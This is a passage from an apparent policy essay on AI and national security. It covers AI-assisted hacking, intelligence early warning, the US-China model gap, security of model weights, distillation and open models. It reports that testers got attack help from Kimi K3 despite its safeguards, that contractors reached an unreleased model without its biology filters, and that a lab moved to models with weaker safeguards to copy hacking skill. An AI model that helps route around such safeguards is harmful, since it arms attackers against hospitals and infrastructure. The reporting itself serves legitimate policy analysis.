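| Hacking | Plain: dozens of targets per group, malicious software rebuilt automatically | Some: individuals can do a team's work, and models complete whole attacks in tests | Success against alert defenders, and attacks with privately run models |
| Surveillance and weapons intelligence | Plain: one official can do the work of several | None in the published cases | Use inside governments' own systems |
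| Biology | Some: faster planning, analysis and writing | Uncertain for the newest models | Any effect on a state weapons programme |
| Influence | Plain: thousands of articles from one small firm | Little | Changed minds, and harm to individual targets |

For a state, speed and new ability are harder to separate than the columns suggest. A service that could always have attacked 30 organisations in a year, and can now attack them in a month, has gained no new technique, but its victims would still notice the faster pace.

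The hacking cases are evidence against the view that AI gives attackers little help, and they most strongly support the argument for resilience. Hackers got in through stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, problems that organisations can fix without knowing which AI model the attacker used. The Russian group's self-repairing software is the exception, because it defeats a cheap and common defence.

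Anthropic, OpenAI and Google investigated and published these cases on their own initiative, as supporters of voluntary cooperation can fairly point out. Those who favor binding duties can reply that the companies also decided what to leave out. The bills these supporters back would not fully solve this problem, because even the FRONTIER Act's incident rule would probably not have covered the 2025 campaign.

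The capability tests support examining models before release, whether or not the law requires it. Models' abilities can grow nearly sixfold in a year, so last year's assessment of a developer's models is not much use. The same pace supports the White House's worry that Congress will write rules for models that no longer matter. Warner used the NSA test to argue for compulsory testing, but the agencies got their result, and a list of flaws to repair, through a voluntary programme.

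The biological cases best support the argument that Congress should order planning. Anthropic learned from its own records what state-funded scientists were working on, and it voluntarily shared some findings with the authorities. No law designates an agency to receive such findings and combine them with existing intelligence and scientific knowledge. The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from influence operations, at least those that aim to sway a large public.

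The biggest gap in the evidence is in hacking, and investigators could narrow it. Firms such as Mandiant investigate break-ins regardless of which AI model, if any, the attacker used. If they recorded how long each stage of an attack took and whether the attackers' tools showed signs of AI, and published the totals every year, people could begin to compare attacks with and without AI.

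## Whether intelligence agencies can give early warning

Early warning is notice of a threat that reaches someone able to act, early enough for the action to matter. Most of the published misuse cases came to light after the attackers had already stolen something. A hospital needs to hear that a certain group is attacking a certain kind of equipment. A president needs to hear that a foreign laboratory is close to developing a capability nobody expected it to have for years. The second kind of warning is much harder to get, and an agency that is good at warning hospitals can still miss what a laboratory is doing.

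### How a warning works

Suppose American officials want to know when a Chinese laboratory has a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. They begin by choosing indicators, which are observable signs that the laboratory is more or less likely to have such a model. They should choose them in advance, because almost any fact looks like a sign once people know what happened.

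Someone then has to collect the evidence by photographing a data centre, reading purchase orders, downloading a model or recruiting an engineer. Analysts judge how likely it is that the laboratory has such a model. Someone has to warn a person who can act, in a form that person may lawfully read, because a power company's security chief without a clearance can't use a top-secret report. That person then has to act, perhaps by fixing equipment or bringing in more staff.

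A warning fails if any of these steps fails. If each of the five steps worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a warning would succeed only about 33 percent of the time. Raising one step to 95 percent would increase that to just 39 percent, which is a reason to be wary of plans that improve only collection.

*Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, is the classic account of why warnings fail. In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and Washington had good evidence that war was near. But it also had many reports pointing to other targets, and commanders in Hawaii were worried about sabotage. Wohlstetter called the useful evidence "signals" and the rest "noise". The signals were easy to pick out only after the attack.

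The political scientist Richard Betts went further in his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, arguing that such failures are inevitable. He put more blame on leaders who doubt a warning or respond too late than on the people who collect intelligence. He also thought that most reforms create new problems. Analysts ordered to warn sooner raise more false alarms, and leaders stop listening. Israel mobilised in May 1973 against an Egyptian attack that never came, and its leaders were slow to believe the signs of a real one that October.

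Important advances in AI can be hard to pick out because there are so many models and developers usually present each new one as significant. China alone has more than 1,100 language models, according to the Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

### Signs of foreign AI progress

| Sign | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
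| Chips: large orders, smuggling, new factories | How large a model a laboratory could train | The chips may run a shopping site, and better methods need fewer chips |
| Power: new substations, heat from a data centre | How much computing is going on, and when | Training a model and serving customers can look alike from outside |
| Hiring: a laboratory recruits hackers or virologists | A change in what the laboratory is working on | Defensive and medical research needs the same people |
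| Published models and papers | What a model can actually do | The laboratory may keep its best model to itself |
| Procurement by an army or spy service | What a state intends to use AI for | Officials buy systems that turn out not to work |

Analysts can measure ability directly only when a model is published. Other signs show the means or the intention to build something, and analysts have to infer the rest.

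A sudden stop in publishing can also be a warning sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If a Chinese laboratory that had always released its models suddenly stopped, it might have found something valuable, but it might also have run out of money or decided to charge for its work.

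### What an alarm is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much to trust an alarm. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has crossed some dangerous threshold. They have an indicator that fires 80 percent of the time if the rival has crossed it and 10 percent of the time if it has not. If the indicator fires, the chance that the rival has crossed the threshold rises to about 30 percent.

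In 1,000 situations like this one, the rival would have crossed the threshold in 50, and the indicator would fire in 40 of those. It would also fire in 95 of the other 950. That makes 135 alarms, of which 40 are real, so when the indicator fires, the chance that the rival has crossed the threshold is 40/135, or about 30 percent. Even though the indicator is fairly good, the alarm is more likely false than true because the rival was unlikely to have crossed the threshold to begin with.

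Another indicator of the same quality would also fire in 32 of the 40 real cases and about 9.5 of the 95 false ones. The probability that a case is real rises to about 77 percent if this indicator fires and falls to about 9 percent if it does not.

This works only if the two indicators err independently. Chip purchases and electricity use can both mislead for the same reason, for example if they come from one data centre that is used to render films. If two agencies rely on the same informant, they have only one indicator, and the probability stays at 30 percent however many reports they write.

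Someone who waited for both alarms would miss 18 of the 50 real cases, compared with 10 for someone who acted on the first indicator alone.

The starting estimate matters as much as the alarm. After one alarm, an official who began at 1 percent would be at about 7 percent, while a colleague who began at 20 percent would be at 67 percent. Much of the argument about foreign AI is between people with different starting estimates, who can read the same report correctly and still disagree about what to do.

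Analysts can estimate that a threat has a 30 percent chance of materializing, but they can't decide whether that is enough to act on. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage, it is worth taking when the chance of that damage is above 10 percent. If it costs $5 billion, the chance has to exceed 50 percent. At 30 percent, it would make sense to pay for repairs to hospital networks, but probably not to start a national project to build AGI. People also disagree about how to value the damage, so elected officials have to make the choice. They would choose better if they had set a threshold before the warning came.

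### The record of official forecasts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, makes the forecasts that are easiest to check, because its analysts attach fixed probability ranges to certain words. "Almost certain" means about 95 percent or more, and "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent.

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of attacks over the next two years, and that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. The timing was about right, since the first published case of a state using AI for most of the work in a spying campaign dates from September 2025. The forecast of more attacks is harder to confirm, because nobody counts attacks that use AI separately from those that don't.

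The analysts also estimated how much AI would help each kind of attacker at each stage of an attack. They expected it to help unskilled hackers most, by letting them write much better deceptive emails. For the most capable states, they expected only minimal help in moving around inside a network after the first break-in. That estimate looks too low, since Chinese hackers were using Claude to try stolen passwords within the two-year forecast period. The analysts assumed no major AI breakthrough and sensibly advised readers to keep that assumption under review.

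NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, has held up less well. It judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Eleven months later, Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated company network on its own. The forecast hasn't strictly failed, because it concerned real attacks, and people still chose the targets in the publicly reported attacks. But the need for skilled people has declined faster than NCSC's analysts expected.

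An event with a 25 to 35 percent chance can easily happen. A hospital manager who took "unlikely" to mean that the threat could be ignored would have prepared badly, though the same document also warned that "technical surprise is likely". Other forecasts in the document proved accurate. The analysts thought it highly likely that skilled attackers would use AI automation to avoid detection by 2027, and the Russian-speaking group that had AI rewrite its malicious software was doing so by the summer of 2026.

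#### The American assessments

American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment contains few dated predictions about AI. In 2024 the agencies correctly predicted that governments would use generative AI to repress their critics abroad, and OpenAI later found Chinese officials doing so. Two years later, the agencies had stopped publishing warnings on this subject. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the assessment had no meaningful mention of AI's role in disinformation or election interference.

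The 2025 assessment appeared in March, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled investors with a cheap and capable model. Its section on Chinese technology describes a boom in generative AI and a large number of new Chinese models (Office of the Director of National Intelligence [ODNI], 2025). The section doesn't name DeepSeek or estimate how far behind China was, so it gave Congress less information about the gap than newspapers did.

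By March 2026, Anthropic had published its account of the Chinese spying campaign, but ODNI (2026) said only that AI had "the potential" to influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. Its section on hacking covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal gangs without mentioning AI. The agencies evidently knew more. Defense One reported that on the day of the release, Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, told senators about an extortion operation in which attackers had used "an AI tool" against governments, hospitals and religious institutions.

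The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's overview of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on the most pressing ones, including specific ongoing operations. Agencies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, and a gap in a public report is weak evidence that they missed something. But most hospitals and power companies receive only the public version, so they were not warned about these threats.

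#### The Five Eyes statement

Three months later, on 22 June 2026, senior cyber security officials from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action with a very different tone. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's own expectations and transform both attack and defence. It says, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

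The statement was right about the direction, and some of what it predicted had already happened. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both completed a full simulated attack by then. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model that could also complete one, appeared less than four weeks after the statement. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop testers who asked for help with attacks.

But the statement is almost impossible to score as a forecast, because the officials named no specific ability, gave no probability and set no end date. Readers interpreted it differently. The security news site CyberScoop took it to mean that hacking ability like that of the best restricted models would be widely available within the year. *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion article in The Bulwark, took it as a warning of attacks that could shut down a regional power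 grid or ground air traffic. CyberScoop's reading has partly come true, but none of the cases that AI companies had published by September came close to the attacks described in The Bulwark.

The officials' advice was more useful than their timing. They told business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, replace unsupported equipment, limit who can log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They admitted that these steps "are not new", but when officials can't say what will happen or when, the best they can do is recommend precautions that are worth taking anyway.

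### DeepSeek, Kimi and the size of China's lag

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and was the first to upend world stock markets by showing that a Chinese model could challenge American ones, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Investors were surprised, though DeepSeek had shown an early version of its reasoning model in November 2024 and published a strong general model with a detailed technical report that December. Anyone could have collected this evidence, so the failure was in judging what it meant or in getting someone to listen. No public record shows whether intelligence agencies had warned the White House.

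R1 also gave analysts less reason to rely on chip supply as an indicator of AI capability. American export controls had limited the chips DeepSeek could buy, and anyone who estimated China's capability from its supply of advanced chips would have guessed too low.

Since then the government has gained a better tool, CAISI's direct testing of Chinese models. The center first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks, and the American models did better on nearly all of them (Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*). In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind American models. It also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies could compete at that level, so officials who want early warning have more laboratories to watch.

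#### How testers turn scores into months

The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows how testers estimate a lag in months. CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations, treating each model as a pupil and each task as a question. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

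On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving any given task. The testers found that the American model V4 most resembled was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. They differ from CAISI's results mostly because of the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included tasks that DeepSeek could not have seen. On one such test, rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 scored 44 percent. On a well-known set of science questions, they scored 96 and 90 percent. Both sets of scores are accurate, but the science questions alone make V4 look nearly equal to GPT-5.5.

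#### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's figures, as CAISI read them | April 2026 | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Assessments in The Cipher Brief | June 2026 | Open Chinese models and the best American ones | 3 to 6 months |
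| Epoch AI, in the same article | June 2026 | The same | About 7 months |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | 2026 | Open models and the best models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | October 2026 | Scores on one public test, LiveBench | 3 percent |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |

The last estimate, in Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is that export controls and a crackdown on distillation are slowing Chinese laboratories. But a month earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap was shrinking, from 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May and 3 percent in October. These findings can both be true, because once the best models score above 80 out of 100 on a test, a model that catches up on the easier questions will seem to have nearly closed the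 gap, even if it still fails most of the difficult ones.

Kimi K3 showed how this can confuse officials. American policymakers had taken comfort in a Chinese lag of 6 to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then in July the model beat the best American ones at designing web pages and similar work. One ranking of overall intelligence placed it third in the world, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models, The Korea Times reported. UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability and found it significantly below that of the newest frontier models. An official who had asked beforehand about hacking in particular would have had little reason for alarm in July.

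The longer-term narrowing of the US lead over China in AI is harder to dismiss. DW (2026) describes China as having gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind. Estimates of the current gap range from three to nine months, but all put it at less than a year.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research group GovAI, thinks American anxiety has little to do with the measured gap between US and Chinese models. Qian points out that tests have put Chinese models behind for the past year, yet people keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, officials can't use any measurement of the gap to decide whether to relax or worry.

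The lag provides one kind of early warning. If open models match the best American ones after four to seven months, a test of an unreleased American model is also a forecast of what foreign hackers will soon be able to download. Kimi K3 finished its simulated attack three months after Mythos Preview did. Power companies that heard in April what Mythos Preview could do had at least three months to prepare.

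This method fails for a model that a foreign laboratory keeps secret. CAISI can test only models it can obtain, and the table compares only released models, so it would not include a Chinese model built for an intelligence service. To learn about such a model, the government would need spies, intercepted messages or a leak from a careless supplier. The DNI has orders to make gathering such intelligence a priority, but the public can't tell whether the agencies have found anything.

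### Proposed repairs

Most of the proposals deal with the later steps, especially getting a warning to someone who can use it. The main one is section 701 of the U.S. Senate's intelligence bill, S. 4615. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the NSA would have to start a three-year trial of giving AI companies intelligence about foreigners who exploit access to American AI systems. A company might learn, for example, which false names and payment cards a foreign intelligence service was using to open accounts.

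The NSA would have to write rules for removing secrets from its reports so that companies could use the reports. One method is the tear line, a mark in a classified report below which the text leaves out how the agency got the information. Companies could also receive fuller reports through employees with security clearances. The NSA could deal with companies individually or in groups, but it could not use the trial to set standards for AI or to favour one company over another.

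To be a "covered person" under the bill, a company must develop, deploy or operate AI models or the infrastructure behind them, and must also provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A company without such contracts would not qualify, however strong its models were. The contract requirement is presumably meant to select partners who already know how to handle secrets. But a foreign intelligence service has no reason to prefer companies with defence contracts, and a new company with a good model and a small security team may be the easiest target. A developer that lost its government work in a dispute like Anthropic's could also stop receiving warnings.

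The secrecy rules make this worse, because a company in the trial could not pass the intelligence to one outside it without the NSA's permission. If the agency told OpenAI about a false customer who was also using a start-up's model, OpenAI could close the customer's account but would need permission to warn the start-up. The definition also requires a covered person to be "a United States citizen", a term that usually refers to individuals rather than corporations, so negotiators might want to fix that as well.

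The NSA would have to report the trial's results to Congress 90 days before the trial ended, which could be about three years and three months after the bill became law. At the recent pace of progress, the companies could have replaced their models several times by then.

Section 704 would help with an earlier step by improving what analysts know about the models themselves. The NSA's AI Security Center would open a test-bed, a secure set of computers where university and company researchers could study AI security at a subsidised price. Developers could let researchers test commercial models there before release. The NSA would use the findings in its advice to developers about foreign misuse. Researchers could publish any results that didn't reveal classified information or a company's secrets.

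This would make good use of the lag between American and open models if developers took part. Their participation would be voluntary, because the test-bed could hold a proprietary model only with its owner's consent. But testing an open Chinese model would require no consent, and section 704 does not stop the NSA from offering one to researchers on the day it is released.

Neither section would improve warning of a rival's secret model. Section 611 of the same bill is called "China-Taiwan Strategic Warning Task Force", but the bill's title on AI contains no such task force.

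The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, has proposed another design for an early-warning system for AI threats. People who discover a dangerous new ability in a model would report it to a government coordinator, who would alert the agencies and companies best placed to prepare before the ability became widely known. The failed section 504 and Emil Michael's planned reporting system have the same aim. The coordinator is the valuable part of the proposal, because a researcher who finds such an ability today has to guess which agency to call.

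Researchers at RAND, which does much of its work for the Defense Department, have focused on what to do when warning is poor. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd list the sudden appearance of a decisive new weapon as one of the problems. They advise against a strategy that depends on a single forecast of how AI will develop. Their advice is consistent with the case for resilience and close to Betts's conclusion that governments should expect some warnings to fail and prepare for the consequences.

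### Limits on collection and staff

Better sharing helps little if the agencies have less intelligence to share. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let them require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme (KIOS, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026).

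Its value for warning about AI is probably uneven. If a Chinese laboratory keeps its messages on Chinese services, American companies have none of them to hand over. But the laboratory's foreign suppliers, the engineers it tries to recruit and the front companies that buy its chips are more likely to use American email services.

Congress let the law expire on 12 June 2026. The House had voted in April to extend it until 2029, but the Senate refused to take up that bill, and the House defeated another extension the day before the deadline. The main dispute was about Americans' messages with foreign targets, which the agencies collect and the FBI can search for without a warrant. Members of both parties want to require one.

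Collection has continued despite the lapse, because a special court approves the programme a year at a time and the law lets each approval run its full term even if the statute lapses. The current approval lasts until 17 March 2027. In November Clayton, now the DNI, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. So The Bulwark's claim that agencies would find it harder to track an AI attack without the law hasn't been borne out yet.

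Clayton still wants a renewal soon, because a company might refuse to comply and challenge the programme in court. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours a warrant rule, told NPR that such a challenge would probably fail quickly. She said the court has 30 days to decide and refusal can cost a company $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, agreed that the lapse was no "horrific risk" but thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could easily remove.

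As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not renewed the law. The senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms (Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Warner thinks the renewal will pass this year only as part of a larger bill. The defense bill is the obvious candidate, though the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposes adding it there. Adding it would give negotiators another dispute to settle in the bill that may also carry the AI provisions.

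The DNI's office has lost staff as well. In August 2025 Gabbard announced cuts of more than 40 percent and closed the group that wrote the government's long-range forecasts. Bill Pulte, a housing official who ran the office briefly in June 2026, fired several political appointees in his first week and sent dozens of borrowed staff back to their own agencies, according to The Bulwark. The article, by someone who helped write the 2004 law that created the office, agrees that it had become bloated but argues that Pulte chose whom to remove for political reasons.

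Smaller offices can sometimes warn faster because fewer people handle each report. But the DNI's analysts are supposed to combine what a recruited engineer tells the CIA with what the NSA reads in a supplier's email. Each agency alone might see only one weak indicator. S. 4615 would give the DNI's analysts more of this work, including the export assessments. Section 303 of the same bill would abolish the intelligence agencies' innovation unit, their chief data officer and their foreign-language programme.

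## Whether powerful models and findings can be kept from foreign rivals

Early notice of a dangerous ability is most useful if officials can keep that ability from foreign rivals, which security specialists call denial. The Commerce Department tried this in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from Mythos and Fable, and Senator Romney's bill would have let the government ban a release altogether. But a rival barred from an American model can still steal its weights, copy the model by querying it, download a similar one, or make the same discovery on its own.

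### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them gets the product of billions of dollars of training.

Most discussions of how well companies guard model weights use a scale from RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a company at that level should be able to stop. They found 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

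| Level | Attackers the company should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
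| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Between levels three and five, the attacker's team grows a hundredfold and its budget a thousandfold.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level three or slightly below. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that Reuters could not verify the story. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not good enough against sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers, and it maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over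 China-Backed Hackers* (2026) describes that admission and quotes two former officials on what should follow.

One of them, Brianna Rosen, worked at the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security. She recommends that they cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive material. These measures slow research, so a company that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors. The other, Anne Neuberger, once led intelligence operations at the NSA and thinks the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". I think the case for binding duties is stronger here than almost anywhere else, because customers can't see how well a company guards its weights and the September accord doesn't cover the subject.

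Level five is still mostly a plan. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write requirements for data centres, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. No leading developer has yet shown that it can meet such a standard and still do research at a competitive speed.

A foreign rival can benefit from secret access to a running model even without its weights. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key, then used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors could reach the model for about two weeks, without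 the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights, but a foreign service that recruited one of these contractors could probably have gained the same access.

#### Ideas that employees carry in their heads

The methods behind a model are harder to guard than its weights because researchers know them, discuss them and write them down in many places. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. A company could therefore keep its weights in an isolated data centre and still lose the knowledge a rival needs to train a similar model. The report identifies 44 kinds of attack and proposes a separate set of five security levels for such knowledge.

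A former CIA officer told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that a Google engineer had already stolen AI secrets for China and used them to build a company (Macias, 2026, *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*). David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June that China combines hacking with human spies, academic partnerships and commercial investment (IANS, *US warns China stealing AI secrets*). Cutting a data centre off from the internet mainly protects against the hacking.

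Former officials made a similar argument to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that Chinese intelligence officers would now be looking at the companies with frontier models, because government no longer holds all the important secrets. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind because, after the September 2001 attacks, counterterrorism drew away people who might have tracked Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, also criticised the administration for easing limits on chip exports to China.

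Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House gave the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific counterintelligence work on quantum computing but set up no equivalent framework for AI, so the gap looks deliberate. The guidance that section 6601 requires from the NSA may help a company defend its own systems, but the FBI is responsible for finding an engineer whom a foreign service has recruited.

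### Distillation

Companies often distil their own models, training a weaker one on a stronger one's answers to make a cheaper version. Answers that show the stronger model's reasoning are especially valuable, because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result.

Chinese laboratories can't openly buy access to Claude, so they go through resellers who open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Some buy saved conversations from these resellers instead. To Claude's American developer, the accounts look like many unrelated customers. In an Associated Press article carried by Michigan Public (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings compared finding the distillers to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack."

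American complaints began with DeepSeek's success in early 2025, when David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to lawmakers in February 2026, Newsday reported. That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web. By September, Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and published counts for five of them:

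| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and the count is a poor measure of how much the laboratories learned. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. China's embassy called the US government's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

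The hidden forwarding also exposed Chinese and Russian secrets to an American company. One user, probably connected with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of someone in Chengdu to what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi, but the requests went to Claude. DeepSeek similarly forwarded work that contained live passwords for a Russian government database. Shutting these channels down protects American technology, but it also ends an accidental source of information about how foreign governments use AI.

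#### How much ability a copy gains

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memorandum that models made by covert distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. Anthropic says its experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The copy lacks the original's safeguards, and Anthropic also found that copying general reasoning can help a model with hacking or dangerous biology even when the stolen answers barely mention either.

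Anthropic gave no figure for these gains and has a commercial reason to emphasise them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, offers a rough outside check. Moonshot had been distilling Claude since at least February, yet the model was still far behind the best American ones at turning flaws into working attacks. Distillation may well have improved Kimi K3, but it didn't close that gap. A clean measurement would compare two copies of one model, trained identically except that only one received Claude's answers. American laboratories could publish such a comparison, though Chinese ones are unlikely to.

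A determined company can protect its own model from distillation, but the distiller then moves on to the least protected model that is good enough. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking ability of Anthropic's Fable, but the filters spoiled its attempts. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, which the public can't use. To prevent distillers from switching models, American laboratories would have to share what they know about suspicious accounts.

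#### What the government did

The House Foreign Affairs Committee responded on 22 April by approving the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require assessments of distillation campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions. The next day Kratsios issued his memorandum, which commits the administration to sharing information with companies and coordinating their defences. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes both measures. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to a listed company without a licence.

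The Commerce Department blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on 23 November. Its stated reason was the risk that the subsidiary would divert restricted chips, Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reported, and Alibaba denies that it ever diverted any. The listing shows that the administration is willing to punish a large Chinese company, but not yet that it will do so for distillation. Chinese laboratories may feel pressure anyway, since The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described American companies and the Commerce Department moving against their methods at the same time in November.

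### Models that anyone can download

A rival doesn't need to steal an American model if it can download one that is nearly as good for free. By most estimates, the best open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

This lag limits how long withholding a model can delay foreign rivals. Suppose an American company finishes a model that can break into hospital networks and keeps it private. Foreign hackers who neither steal nor distil it must wait until the company releases it or an open model with the same ability appears, whichever comes first. If open models lag by five months, keeping the American model private for a year delays these hackers by only five months.

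Denying access may also lengthen the lag, since Chinese laboratories can't distil a model they can't reach. This is the best reason to think the past lag understates what a stricter policy could achieve. The evidence from 2026 isn't encouraging, however. Kimi K3 repeated Mythos Preview's simulated network attack only three months later, although Anthropic saw no attempt to distil Mythos Preview. But the similarly capable GPT-5.5 was on public sale during that time, so withholding Mythos Preview alone wasn't a fair test of denying access.

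The administration has been reluctant to act against open models as such. Axios reported that in July it wanted to preserve open development while taking a hard line on China, though it had considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List partly because of their open models. Such a listing could make American businesses stop using the models, but it would do very little to stop foreign hackers who already have copies.

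People who agree that AI makes hacking more dangerous still disagree about whether to allow open models. Zvi argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't deal with catastrophic hacking while letting anyone publish any open model they like. The internet security specialist ekr (2026) accepts that AI currently favours attackers, but thinks trusted developers should keep producing open models. People can run a model locally without sending private data to its provider, but a model downloaded from an untrusted source may behave maliciously. Both can be right, because an American ban would prevent the release of any open model more dangerous than those China already gives away, but would also leave people who need a local model with mainly Chinese ones. As long as the best open models come from China, American restrictions mostly affect who supplies open models.

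### The cryptography findings of December 2026

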